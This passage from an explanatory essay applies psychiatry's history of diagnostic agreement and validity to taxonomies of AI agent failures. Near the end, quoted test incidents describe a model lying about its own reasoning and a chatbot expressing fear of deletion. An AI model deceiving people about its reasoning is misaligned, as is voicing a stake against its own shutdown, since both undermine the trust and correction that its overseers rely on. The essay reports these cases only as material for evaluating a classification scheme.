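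Judges can also agree on a label when they lack the information that defines the correct one. Liu, Tan and colleagues assign their seven modes by rule, and they audited the rules by having three language models label 150 failed runs. To keep the audit blind, they removed the automatic label and the technical flags behind it. But those flags define two of the seven modes, "transaction handle" and "rejected and stuck". The rules had assigned these two modes to 45 of the runs, and none of the models chose either one.

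At least two of the three models still agreed on a label for 132 of the runs (88%). The other 18 runs had no majority, so in at least 27 of the 45, a majority chose a label that contradicted the rules. When there was a majority and the automatic label was one of the other five modes, the two matched 77% of the time. Liu, Tan and colleagues say clearly that this was not human validation, and they use the modes only to compare overall patterns. People who saw the same trimmed runs would probably have done no better on the two missing modes, so the blinding should have removed the automatic label and kept the evidence.

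Giving each judge different instructions makes a shared mistake less likely. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested whether models call a tool when they need one and then use what it returns. A majority vote decided the label for each run, with one vote each from a fixed program, a judge that followed a decision tree, and a judge that had to attribute each part of the answer to evidence. Because the decision-tree judge was a Qwen model, Soni checked whether it favoured Qwen models. It scored them about 6.0 percentage points lower than the evidence judge did and all other models about 6.2 points lower, so there was no sign of favouritism.

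A six-point gap is still larger than the difference between the first and third models in Soni's ranking, which used tools correctly in 86.3% and 82.7% of the tasks that needed them. A judge that is equally strict with every model preserves the ranking, but rates from different judges in different studies can't be compared, even if the studies use the same category names.

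## What happened when psychiatry measured agreement on its diagnoses?

In the 1950s, psychiatrists began measuring how well they agreed on diagnoses. Measured agreement has risen and fallen since then, partly because the definitions changed and partly because researchers changed their testing methods.

In an early study from 1962, Aaron Beck and colleagues had two psychiatrists interview each of 153 patients separately, a few minutes apart. The psychiatrists gave the same specific diagnosis 54% of the time. In *The Psychiatric Nomenclature* (1962), Ward, Beck and colleagues investigated the causes of 40 disagreements. They attributed two to patients telling the psychiatrists different things, 13 to the psychiatrists asking different questions or weighing the same symptoms differently, and 25 to the official list of diagnoses, which had vague definitions and often required one main diagnosis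 for a patient who seemed to have two disorders. Forty disagreements are too few to estimate the share of each cause precisely, but they suggested that clearer definitions would help more than better training.

A comparison of New York and London gave another reason to distrust the definitions. Hospitals in New York reported far more schizophrenia than hospitals in London, and less manic-depressive illness. Researchers on the US–UK Diagnostic Project interviewed patients in both cities using the same partly scripted questions, examined case records and had psychiatrists rate videotapes. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) attributes the large discrepancies to the hospitals' inconsistent diagnostic methods. London psychiatrists would have diagnosed many of New York's schizophrenia patients as manic-depressive. For one videotaped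 patient, 69% of American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia, compared with 2% of British ones. A test of agreement within either country could have missed the problem, because colleagues who train together often share an unwritten definition.

In 1974 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss recalculated the results of six earlier studies using kappa. They considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory, as Boberg and colleagues recount. Schizophrenia had a kappa of 0.57, anxiety 0.45, and affective disorders, which include depression and mania, 0.41. Spitzer and Fleiss concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good".

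The most famous attack on diagnosis from those years is much weaker evidence. In *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973), the psychologist David Rosenhan reported that he and seven other healthy people had gone to 12 hospitals and complained of hearing voices. Every hospital admitted them, and all but one diagnosed schizophrenia. The journalist Susannah Cahalan tried to trace the participants for her book *The Great Pretender* (2019) and couldn't find most of them. She also found hospital records in which Rosenhan described worse symptoms than he had published. Even taken at face value, his report describes hospitals agreeing on a false diagnosis, so it isn't evidence of low agreement.

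### Criteria that clinicians could count

Eli Robins, Samuel Guze and others at Washington University in St. Louis had already started writing stricter definitions because they were dissatisfied with diagnoses that rested on clinical opinion. In the early 1970s they published explicit criteria for about a dozen disorders. Spitzer expanded these criteria for research, and when he led the next revision of the American manual, DSM-III (1980), he based it on them.

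The first DSM called disorders "reactions", such as "schizophrenic reaction", which implied a psychological theory of their cause. DSM-III removed most assumptions about causes and listed symptoms, with rules for counting them. To diagnose a major depressive episode, a clinician had to find low mood or loss of interest, plus at least four of eight listed symptoms nearly every day for two weeks. Under the manual's rules of precedence, a diagnosis such as schizophrenia ruled out a less severe one such as generalized anxiety disorder, so clinicians no longer had to choose which of two overlapping diagnoses to record.

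These changes had drawbacks. The St. Louis criteria included a category for "undiagnosed psychiatric illness", and Surís and colleagues note that Guze's team found it applied to as many as a third of their cases. Strict definitions can raise agreement partly by sending ambiguous patients to a residual category. Precedence rules also hide information. When the 1987 revision dropped them, researchers started finding many more patients with several disorders at once. A failure taxonomy that allows only one label per run may raise agreement in the same way, by hiding failures that occur together.

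Explicit criteria improved agreement on some diagnoses even before DSM-III. In a 1977 study by Helzer and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed the same patients twice, and kappa was 0.82 for mania and 0.76 for anxiety. Kappa for schizophrenia was 0.58, almost exactly what Spitzer and Fleiss had found in the older studies. Explicit criteria are therefore worth writing, but researchers need to check their effect in each category.

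The DSM-III field trials seemed to show good agreement, with an overall kappa of 0.72 for the main clinical disorders and 0.64 for personality disorders and related conditions. In *The Selling of DSM* (1992), Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins, professors of social work, objected that many of the figures were for broad classes of disorder, so two clinicians could diagnose different disorders in the same class and still count as agreeing. They also thought the researchers had done too little to control how clinicians carried out the trials.

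The trials' design partly supports these objections. Clinicians chose which of their own patients to include, and the organisers trusted them to make their diagnoses independently. For about a third of the patients, both clinicians rated a single interview that one of them conducted. Many diagnoses had fewer than six patients, and four had a perfect kappa of 1.00 with three or fewer cases each. Among patients whom two clinicians interviewed separately, overall kappa was 0.66. That is still respectable, but the trials couldn't show how much of that agreement came from the new criteria, because no comparison group used the old ones.

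### Two interviews or one recording?

Thirty years later, the DSM-5 field trials were a harder test of agreement. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes trials at 11 academic centres. The researchers recruited consecutive patients, including those with several disorders or an unclear presentation, and randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians. The clinicians interviewed the patient on separate occasions in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis, and then completed a computerised checklist of criteria.

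Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients for a reasonably precise estimate, five had a kappa of at least 0.60, nine fell between 0.40 and 0.59, and nine were lower. Post-traumatic stress disorder did well, at 0.67. Several of the best-known diagnoses did worse than in earlier studies:

| Diagnosis | Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974 | Helzer and colleagues, 1977 | DSM-III trials, 1980 | DSM-5 trials, 2013 |
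|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar I disorder | 0.41 (all affective disorders) | 0.82 | 0.83 (all affective disorders) | 0.56 |
| Depression | Included above | 0.55 | Included above | 0.28 |
| Anxiety or generalized anxiety disorder | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

Some of these comparisons set a broad class against a single disorder, so the fall from 0.83 to 0.28 overstates the decline. But 0.28 is low by any standard. At the Dallas site, major depression had a kappa of 0.27, and an estimated 37% of the clinic's patients had the diagnosis. If one clinician diagnosed it, there was about a 54% chance that the other would too. If the first clinician didn't diagnose it, the chance was still 27%. (The chance of a second positive diagnosis after a first is kappa + P(1 − kappa), where P is the share of patients with the diagnosis, and after a negative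 one it is P(1 − kappa).)

Agreement also varied widely between hospitals that used the same criteria. The kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, and the kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. A kappa from one research group may depend as much on the group's coders and cases as on the category.

The criteria for major depression hadn't changed since DSM-IV, so new wording can't explain the low figure. Regier and colleagues attribute it to the mixture of symptoms in ordinary patients. Suppose a patient qualifies for post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, generalized anxiety disorder and alcohol use disorder. One clinician records all four, while another decides that the post-traumatic stress disorder explains all the symptoms and records only that. They agree on one diagnosis and disagree on three,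 although they may have noticed the same symptoms. Coders who can assign several labels to a failed run must likewise choose whether to label only a cause or its consequences too.

The organisers had also expected lower figures because of the design. Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues pointed out in *Moving Toward DSM-5* (2010) that earlier trials relied heavily on clinicians observing the same interview. Such trials can't detect disagreement that arises when interviewers apply the criteria differently or patients give different answers on different days. Helena Kraemer, a statistician on the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News in *DSM-5 Emphasizes Diagnostic Reliability* (2012) that past methods had "likely produced inflated results".

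Chmielewski and colleagues tested this explanation in *Method Matters* (2015) by applying both methods to DSM-IV diagnoses. They gave 339 psychiatric patients a structured interview. For 49 of them, a second rater listened to a recording, and kappa averaged 0.80. For 218, a different interviewer conducted a new interview, and kappa averaged 0.47. The criteria were the same in both comparisons, so the method alone could account for most of the apparent decline between the DSM-IV and DSM-5 trials.

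Someone listening to a recording can't ask a follow-up question or discover a symptom that the interviewer missed. If the interviewer skips the questions about mania, the listener also learns that the interviewer has ruled it out. Separate interviews avoid both problems, but they can introduce another kind of error. For *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020) had 60 people interviewed twice and found more cases of most disorders in the first interview. People may report less when they answer the same long list of questions again. But in Chmielewski's study, patients' own ratings of their symptoms were highly stable, and changes in those ratings didn't go with changes in diagnosis, so most of the disagreement there probably came from the interviewers.

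Reading an agent's trace is like listening to a recording, because every coder sees the same words. To describe how an agent tends to fail, researchers should also rerun the task, since the agent may fail differently the second time.

Standardising the interview reduces disagreement but does not eliminate it. Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, combined 46 studies in which a total of 8,146 participants had such an interview twice. The pooled kappa was 0.65 for mental disorders and 0.72 for substance use disorders. It ranged from 0.55 for non-affective psychoses to 0.81 for opioid use disorders. Results differed widely between studies, and neither small samples nor the interval between interviews explained the differences.

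### How 0.46 became "good"

Kraemer and four colleagues stated their expectations for the DSM-5 trials in January 2012, before the results were available. Mad in America's *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, a critical essay, quotes them as saying a kappa above 0.8 would "be almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "cause for celebration". They called 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable.

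They defended these standards by comparing psychiatry with the rest of medicine. Repeat examinations for anaemia, which clinicians judged by looking at the lining of the eyelid, had kappas of 0.36 to 0.60, and findings from pelvic examinations had kappas of only 0.07 to 0.26. A critic in Psychiatric Times called the new standards "a drastic lowering of the bar" and a return to the years before DSM-III. Others pointed out that separate interviews in the DSM-III trials had already produced an overall kappa of 0.66.

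The comparison with medicine is a good reason not to expect near-perfect agreement. It doesn't show that a kappa of 0.3 is adequate for deciding how to treat someone, because the pelvic examinations may have been inadequate too. Kraemer's other argument, that random errors easily overwhelm a rare diagnosis, is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the figure for major depression, which was common at every adult site that tested it.

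When Regier and colleagues reported the results of the DSM-5 trials, they called kappas from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable", 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and 0.60 to 0.79 "very good". The schizophrenia kappa of 0.46 was therefore "good" in 2013, but Spitzer and Fleiss would have found it unsatisfactory in 1974, and it is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. Researchers still use these labels inconsistently. Xie and colleagues describe their overall kappa of 0.69 as "moderate", although it would be "very good" on the scale used for the DSM-5 trials.

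The cut-offs affected which diagnoses the task force kept. Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis, had a kappa of about zero because clinicians couldn't distinguish it from depression or generalized anxiety. Psychiatric News (2012) reported that the task force had substantially revised or withdrawn the diagnoses in the "unacceptable" range, below 0.20. Generalized anxiety disorder, already in the manual, scored 0.20 and counted as "questionable", although its confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.36.

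Kraemer and colleagues were right to publish their standards for agreement before they had the results, and makers of a failure taxonomy should do the same. A minimum borrowed from another field or from the results of recent papers will tend to drop when results get worse.

### A thousand doctors and nine cases

In July 2026 Boberg and colleagues published a test in which every doctor assessing a case had the same information. The 1,038 participants worked in adult psychiatry in 15 European and four South American countries. Each read one or two of nine written cases, assigned at random, and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification. The researchers adapted two cases from a published casebook and wrote the other seven, each to meet the criteria for a particular disorder. They agreed on a reference diagnosis for each new case, which senior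 psychiatrists then reviewed independently.

Two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.51). Beck's psychiatrists agreed 54% of the time in 1962, although they interviewed real patients and used different categories.

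Experience made little difference to agreement. Alpha was 0.50 among psychiatrists and 0.45 among both trainees and other doctors, differences that were not statistically significant. Agreement also did not differ significantly between doctors with under five years' experience and those with 15 or more.

Doctors did very well on three cases: 94% recognised bipolar disorder, 92% obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and 88% depression. The other six were harder.

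| Reference diagnosis | Doctors who chose it | Most common alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, case 1 | 37% | OCD, 41% |
| Schizophrenia, case 2 | 43% | Personality disorder, 45% |
| Schizophrenia, case 3 | 54% | Bipolar disorder, 25% |
| Schizotypal disorder | 38% | Autism spectrum disorder, 21% |
| Anxiety disorder | 73% | Depressive disorder, 17% |
| Personality disorder | 72% | Bipolar disorder, 13% |

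The disagreements followed a pattern. In case 1, nearly four-fifths of the doctors chose either OCD or schizophrenia, whereas random guesses would have been spread across the list. Boberg and colleagues suggest that many doctors fixed on a conspicuous feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms. Under ICD-10's rules of precedence, the psychotic symptoms should have decided the diagnosis. These doctors might recognise OCD in a textbook case and still apply the label too widely.

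Taking the most common answer doesn't correct a mistake that many doctors share. In cases 1 and 2 the most common answer differed from the reference diagnosis, and it would probably have stayed the same if another thousand doctors had been asked. The reference may instead have been wrong. The researchers describe their reference diagnoses as informed points of comparison, and a different group of experts might have agreed with the majority.

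The overall alpha depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose. The published shares imply that two doctors would agree about a third of the time on the four schizophrenia and schizotypal cases and about 72% of the time on the other five. With fewer schizophrenia cases, the same doctors would have looked more reliable. Some design features, such as the short list of diagnoses and the grouping of related disorders, probably raised agreement, but the doctors read written cases and couldn't ask the patient anything, which may have lowered it.

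The study measured how doctors use familiar diagnostic names when they work as usual. The researchers never told them to go through ICD-10's criteria one by one, so the study also doesn't show how well the criteria work when people follow them. Users of a failure taxonomy will often work the same way, choosing "goal deviation" without rereading the definition because the name seems to fit. A table of which labels they confuse would show which rules they are ignoring.

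## Why did agreement not make psychiatric diagnoses valid?

Doctors could all agree on which patients have schizophrenia, and schizophrenia might still be two illnesses, or one end of a range that includes bipolar disorder. Perfect agreement would show only that the doctors apply the same definition. Researchers need evidence that isn't part of the definition to find out whether it describes a separate illness.

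Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, proposed five kinds of evidence. The table gives an example of each.

| Kind of evidence | Example of a supporting finding or step |
|---|---|
| Clinical description | Patients with the same symptoms also tend to fall ill at about the same age. |
| Laboratory studies | Brain tissue from people with Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease has a spongy structure that pathologists can recognise. |
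| Delimitation from other disorders | Researchers leave out patients whose delusions occur only during severe depression, so that the group doesn't mix two disorders. |
| Follow-up studies | Five years later, most of the patients still have the same diagnosis and have fared similarly. |
| Family studies | The disorder is more common among the patients' close relatives than among other people. |

Robins and Guze tried this on schizophrenia. Some patients with the diagnosis recover well and others stay ill. The two groups also differed in follow-up and family studies, so Robins and Guze concluded that "good prognosis schizophrenia" was a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. Their work was the basis for DSM-III's distinction between schizophrenia and "schizophreniform disorder".

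Psychiatry had very little laboratory evidence in 1970. As Surís and colleagues explain, Robins and Guze expected researchers to keep adjusting the criteria as better data arrived.

### A boundary or a useful label?

Kendell and Jablensky objected in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2003) that the five kinds of evidence assume disorders are separate things. Robins and Guze wrote that a higher rate of a disorder among patients' relatives "strongly indicates" a valid entity. But height also runs in families, and no gap separates tall people from everyone else. Robins and Guze also thought that imperfect predictions of outcome meant the criteria needed refining, but if patients vary continuously, no refinement will remove the overlap.

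Kendell and Jablensky therefore proposed a stricter standard. If symptoms define a diagnosis, researchers must show a "zone of rarity" around it, meaning that few people fall between this disorder and its neighbours or between it and normality. If something more basic defines it, such as a gene or a change in tissue, that feature must differ clearly from those of similar conditions. Down's syndrome meets this second requirement because its defining feature is an extra chromosome 21. Some people have only part of the extra chromosome, or have it in only some of their cells, but these cases are too rare to invalidate the category.

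Researchers can find a boundary between two disorders without knowing their causes. Suppose they recruit everyone with psychosis in one region and score each patient on a scale from typical schizophrenia to typical bipolar disorder. If most patients score near one end or the other, the gap between them is a natural place to draw the line. If most score in the middle, any line is arbitrary. Researchers can also check whether outcomes change abruptly at some level of symptoms or worsen steadily.

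Most attempts to find such boundaries had failed by 2003. But Kendell and Jablensky considered most boundaries unproven rather than disproven. They wrote that few researchers had done the right kind of study, and that some statistical analyses had found distinct clusters of patients with mania, depression and acute schizophrenia.

Kendell and Jablensky say a diagnosis without a proven boundary can still have utility if it gives nontrivial information about a patient's likely future or response to treatment, or suggests testable ideas about biological and social factors. They treat validity as all-or-nothing, while utility comes in degrees and depends on who is using the category and why.

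Schizophrenia shows that a diagnosis can be useful before anyone has shown it to be valid. At least one study had distinguished it statistically from other syndromes, but Kendell and Jablensky didn't think anyone could yet call it valid. Rival definitions of schizophrenia select overlapping but different groups of patients, which is a reason for doubt, because most definitions would select the same people if a clear gap separated it from other disorders. Yet they thought the diagnosis might be invaluable to a psychiatrist, who can use it to judge a patient's prospects, but of little use to a criminal lawyer.

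They also noticed that the DSM-IV definition predicts outcome well largely because it requires some chronicity. People who recover quickly never receive the diagnosis, so the patients who do receive it have worse outcomes. Similarly, a failure mode defined as "repeats a step until it runs out of turns" will predict failed runs almost perfectly, but only because the definition includes running out of turns.

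In the TRAIL corpus, "rate limiting" would probably be valid by Kendell and Jablensky's second route, because the server's error code shows whether it occurred. "Goal deviation" would need a zone of rarity, meaning that most agents would either clearly stick to the task or clearly stray from it, with few cases in between.

This is a demanding standard. Kendell and Jablensky concede that no natural boundary separates high from normal blood pressure, and doctors treat high blood pressure anyway. An engineer choosing a repair mostly needs a useful category, but someone who claims that agents fail in exactly nine distinct ways also needs to show the boundaries between them.

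### Evidence against the boundaries

About half of psychiatric patients have more than one diagnosis, according to *Shared genetic architecture of cortical morphology and psychiatric disorders*. This comorbidity is what we'd expect if the manual had divided single conditions into several diagnoses. But separate diseases can also occur together, as chronic bronchitis, emphysema and asthma do in many of the patients Kendell and Jablensky describe. Doctors can distinguish these three because each involves a different change in the lungs. Most psychiatric disorders have no such independent marker, so it is hard to tell whether a patient with depression and anxiety has two disorders or one.

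People with the same diagnosis can also differ a great deal. Because major depression requires only five of nine symptoms, two patients with the diagnosis may share just one. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* (Fried, 2015) cites a study from the same year in which Fried and Randolph Nesse counted 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 people with the diagnosis. Only 1.8% of those people had the most common profile.

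The count of 1,030 depends on how finely researchers divide the symptoms. Only 227 combinations of the manual's nine yes-or-no criteria qualify for the diagnosis, so researchers can reach 1,030 only by separating symptoms that the manual combines, such as insomnia and sleeping too much. *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample* used a nine-question survey and found much less variety. Among people with clinically relevant symptoms, eight profiles accounted for 55.6%, and about a quarter had all nine symptoms.

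One infection can cause different symptoms in different people, so varied symptoms don't prove that a category mixes several illnesses. They are a bigger problem if the cause or the best treatment varies with them. They also make it risky to study depression by comparing symptom totals, since people with the same total may have quite different symptoms.

Genetic studies give more direct evidence about the boundaries between disorders. A genetic correlation measures how closely the effects of inherited variants on two disorders match, where 0 means no overall relationship and 1 means a complete match. *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* reports a correlation of 0.68 between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and notes that Parkinson's and Alzheimer's diseases, by contrast, remain genetically distinct. The correlation between anxiety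 and major depression is 0.91.

The newest large study, *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (Grotzinger, Werme and colleagues, 2026), looked for genetic influences that several disorders share. One group of influences links schizophrenia with bipolar disorder and involves many genes that are active in excitatory neurons, which prompt other neurons to fire. Another underlies "internalizing" disorders, such as depression and anxiety, and has more to do with the cells that insulate nerve fibres. *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders* lists three further groups, for compulsive, neurodevelopmental and substance use disorders, and reports that the five-group model still fits with updated data on three disorders.

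These results are strong evidence against some boundaries, particularly the one between anxiety and depression, but they don't show that all psychiatric disorders are the same. The average genetic correlation across 11 diagnoses was only 0.28, and even the correlation of 0.68 between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder leaves room for influences that affect the two differently. A gene can also contribute to two separate illnesses, as smoking contributes to both lung cancer and heart disease.

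Treatments also cross diagnostic boundaries. Doctors prescribe the same antidepressants for depression, several anxiety disorders and obsessive–compulsive disorder, and patients with the same diagnosis may need different treatments. *The Future DSM* (Aftab, 2026) describes evidence, reviewed by the committee planning the next manual, that about a quarter of people with depression show reduced activity in brain regions involved in cognitive control. These patients respond poorly to the usual antidepressants but benefit from cognitive behaviour therapy or magnetic stimulation of the brain. The committee also reviewed three "biotypes" of psychosis, based on brain recordings, scans, eye tracking and cognitive tests, which cut across the standard diagnoses. Patients with one of the measured features may do better on the drug clozapine, though researchers still have to confirm this.

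The lack of clear boundaries may also explain some of the disagreement between clinicians. If many patients are close to an arbitrary line, small differences in how two clinicians weigh a symptom will put the same person on different sides of it, and better wording of the criteria can't fully prevent that. This could be part of why major depression had a kappa of only 0.28 in the DSM-5 field trials.

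### Why a category is hard to remove

Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, warned in 2010 about reification, which means treating an invented category as if it were a thing in nature. The criteria in DSM-III were meant to be provisional. But grant applicants, journal editors and drug companies came to organise their work by the manual's categories, which made it hard to collect evidence that the categories were wrong.

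In a typical study of major depression, researchers compare people who meet the criteria with healthy volunteers. They exclude people with four symptoms, who just miss the diagnosis, and perhaps people who also have an anxiety disorder. They may find a real difference between the two groups, but they have left out everyone who could show whether the cutoff belongs at five symptoms or whether depression and anxiety are separate disorders. Hundreds of such studies can produce a large literature on the diagnosis without testing its boundaries.

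Kendell and Jablensky recommend studying a population broader than any one diagnosis, such as everyone with psychosis. They accept that researchers should define their patients explicitly, but think editors and funders are rarely justified in insisting on the official definition when nobody has shown it to be valid. Teams that build failure taxonomies can fairly easily avoid being tied to unvalidated categories by keeping complete traces, including those of successful runs, so that someone can later sort them by a different scheme. Nobody can check from the labels alone whether the original category boundaries were right.

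Reification also leads people to mistake a label for an explanation. A doctor who says that a patient hears voices because of schizophrenia has explained very little, since hearing voices is part of what led to the diagnosis. Similarly, saying that an agent went off task because of "goal deviation" explains very little, since the label just means that the agent went off task.

### Measuring along dimensions

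Hyman's successor, Thomas Insel, went further in April 2013, shortly before DSM-5 appeared. He wrote that DSM was reliable but lacked validity, and that the institute would shift its research funding away from DSM categories. He preferred the institute's own Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), in which researchers start with a basic function, such as the response to threat or the ability to hold information in mind, and study it at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and what people report. An RDoC study might measure the response to threat in everyone who attends an anxiety clinic, whatever their diagnosis, and then look for groups of patients with similar results.

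RDoC doesn't tell doctors what to diagnose in their patients. Insel soon agreed, in a joint statement with the American Psychiatric Association, that DSM still contained the best information available for diagnosing patients. Progress since then has been slow. According to Aftab, the association's committee on biological measures acknowledges that no biomarkers except those for Alzheimer's disease are yet accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis.

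To build the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), researchers measure many symptoms in large numbers of people and work out statistically which ones tend to rise and fall together. Low mood, loss of pleasure and excessive worry form a dimension called distress, and fears of particular things form another. The two are related, so HiTOP places both under a broader internalizing dimension. A patient receives a score on each dimension instead of a yes or no for each disorder, so the data still include the symptoms of someone just below the old threshold for a disorder.

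Aftab argues that HiTOP's broad dimensions are more stable than DSM categories and more closely related to outside evidence, such as genetics. Dimensions still need validation, because which dimensions researchers find depends partly on which symptoms they ask about, and two symptoms can rise together for different reasons in different people. A clinician must also decide at what score to offer treatment.

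### The case for keeping categories

That last difficulty is the main practical argument for categories. The committee planning the next DSM points out that clinicians choose among "a set of finite options", such as whether or not to prescribe a drug. Surís and colleagues add that schizophrenia, mood disorders and substance use disorders have different prognoses and need different treatments, and that doctors need common names to teach, communicate and do research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* describes a similar argument that traditional classifications give researchers and clinicians a shared framework.

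These are good arguments for having some categories, but they don't support the particular lines DSM draws. Doctors choose a threshold for high blood pressure by looking at the risk of heart disease on either side of it, but Aftab notes that DSM thresholds don't clearly optimise anything. Spitzer said he chose five symptoms as the threshold for diagnosing depression because "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much".

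In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association proposed to keep diagnoses but to add more information around them. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes an assessment in four parts:

- the patient's circumstances, including income, development, daily functioning and quality of life
- biological measures
- diagnoses, which may be broad or specific
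- symptoms that occur across many disorders, such as anxiety

Aftab gives the committee's example of a patient with prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder. The clinician would record all three diagnoses and their severity, along with the patient's low income, childhood abuse, an overactive response on a brain scan, and anxiety as a problem that cuts across the diagnoses. A clinician with little information could record only "psychosis" or "trauma-related disorder" and be more specific later.

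The committee accepts that DSM diagnoses are not natural kinds (groups that exist in nature whether or not anyone names them) and defends the diagnoses on practical grounds. In Kendell and Jablensky's terms, it claims utility without validity. WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reported that the association had set no strict timetable in January, but the association plans an online manual that it can update continuously. By May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) had reported that the next version would replace "Statistical" in its title with "Scientific".

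Ghaemi and Ruffalo (2026), in *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity*, think the DSM committee is repeating an old mistake. They count 14 valid diagnoses in the research criteria of the 1970s and 292 diagnoses in DSM-III, and conclude that the other 278 were invalid. DSM-III's leaders hoped clear definitions would let later researchers test and correct the diagnoses, but the next two editions changed little. Ghaemi and Ruffalo say that reliability "has not led to validity".

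Their count is too harsh, because a diagnosis that nobody has validated may still turn out to be valid. It is also generous to the original 14, which include schizophrenia, even though schizophrenia fails Kendell and Jablensky's test. But they are right that agreeing on a definition doesn't make anyone test it. Once clinicians had usable definitions, there was little pressure to revise them.

Aftab suggests the modest remedy of publishing separate evidence for each diagnosis on how well clinicians agree on it, how stable it is and what it predicts. Participants at a planning conference for DSM-5 had made a similar suggestion in 2000. If the codebook for a failure taxonomy listed this kind of evidence beside every category, readers would be less likely to assume that "goal deviation" is as well supported as "rate limiting" just because both appear in the same table.

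### A psychiatric manual for AI

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) classifies AI failures in the form of a psychiatric manual. It describes 32 "dysfunctions" under seven headings and gives each one diagnostic criteria, presumed causes, a human counterpart and possible remedies. Hallucination becomes "synthetic confabulation", and an agent caught in useless loops of reasoning has "obsessive-computational disorder". Watson and Hessami say that the psychiatric language is an analogy and that they aren't claiming AI systems are conscious or mentally ill.

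In a test of whether people could apply the names consistently, twelve of the researchers' colleagues, three of whom considered themselves experts, read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose the best of three diagnoses for each. On average, 83.8% of participants gave the most common answer. If all twelve had guessed at random, the average would have been about 48%, because their own guesses help determine which answer is most common. The result is well above chance, but by less than a comparison with the one-in-three chance of guessing a particular answer would suggest.

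Watson and Hessami also report a kappa of 0.70 for one pair of the three experts, but they give no figure for the other two pairs. If chance agreement was about one in three, a kappa of 0.70 means the pair matched on 16 of the 20 incidents. The 95% confidence interval would then run from roughly 0.44 to 0.96.

The descriptions also made the task easier than real coding, because participants could match words without understanding the categories. One description ends with researchers concluding that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the answer options is "Lies about its own reasoning process". Another describes a chatbot "expressing fear of deletion", and one of its options is "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted". Participants also chose from three options, whereas a coder using the full taxonomy would choose from 32.

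They had no option to say that an incident didn't belong in the taxonomy, and some probably didn't. In one, a fault in ordinary caching software showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. In another, an engineer founded a church to worship AI, which is something a person did. Watson and Hessami define a dysfunction as a persistent pattern that goes beyond simple bugs, so neither incident fits their definition.

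Watson and Hessami conclude from the agreement that their categories are "functionally distinct", which agreement alone can't show. Their table matching public incidents to categories is evidence that the names can be applied to real events. They present no evidence that the categories have different causes, predict different outcomes or respond to different remedies, and they acknowledge that the categories still need extensive empirical testing.

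The names can also lead people to assume that each one refers to a real condition. One of the 20 incidents concerns a sorting routine, produced by DeepMind's AlphaDev, that turned 2-1-1 into 2-1-2. According to the description, the bug "signaled internal subagents optimizing conflicting goals", which fits the diagnosis of "operational dissociation syndrome". But the faulty output is no evidence of conflicting subagents. Inspecting the routine's instructions would be a better way to find a repair.

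In another of the incidents, Facebook mistranslated "good morning". Watson and Hessami describe this as an unfounded leap to a hostile meaning, and one of the options is "spurious pattern hyperconnection", or seeing false patterns. Pittaras and McGregor label it limited training data. That label might be wrong, but an engineer can test it by adding data and translating the phrase again.

AI failures resemble psychiatric disorders in some ways. Researchers often have to describe a pattern of behaviour before they know its cause, several problems can occur together, and one may lead to another. The two fields differ in how they can look for causes. Psychiatrists rely on studies of families and long follow-up studies partly because they can't restart a patient from the week before an illness began, while researchers can often do almost exactly that with an AI system.

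Suppose two agents both keep repeating a failed tool call, and so meet the criteria for "obsessive-computational disorder". A researcher could run a hundred copies of each agent from just before its loop, replacing a vague error message with a clear one in half of them. If the clear message stops the loop in the first agent but not in the second, the diagnosis probably covers two different failures with different causes.

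## Are the categories distinct from one another?

To show that two categories differ, researchers have to compare them with each other, because agreement between coders can't show this. The standard method comes from personality testing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommended measuring several traits, each by several methods, and examining all the correlations together.

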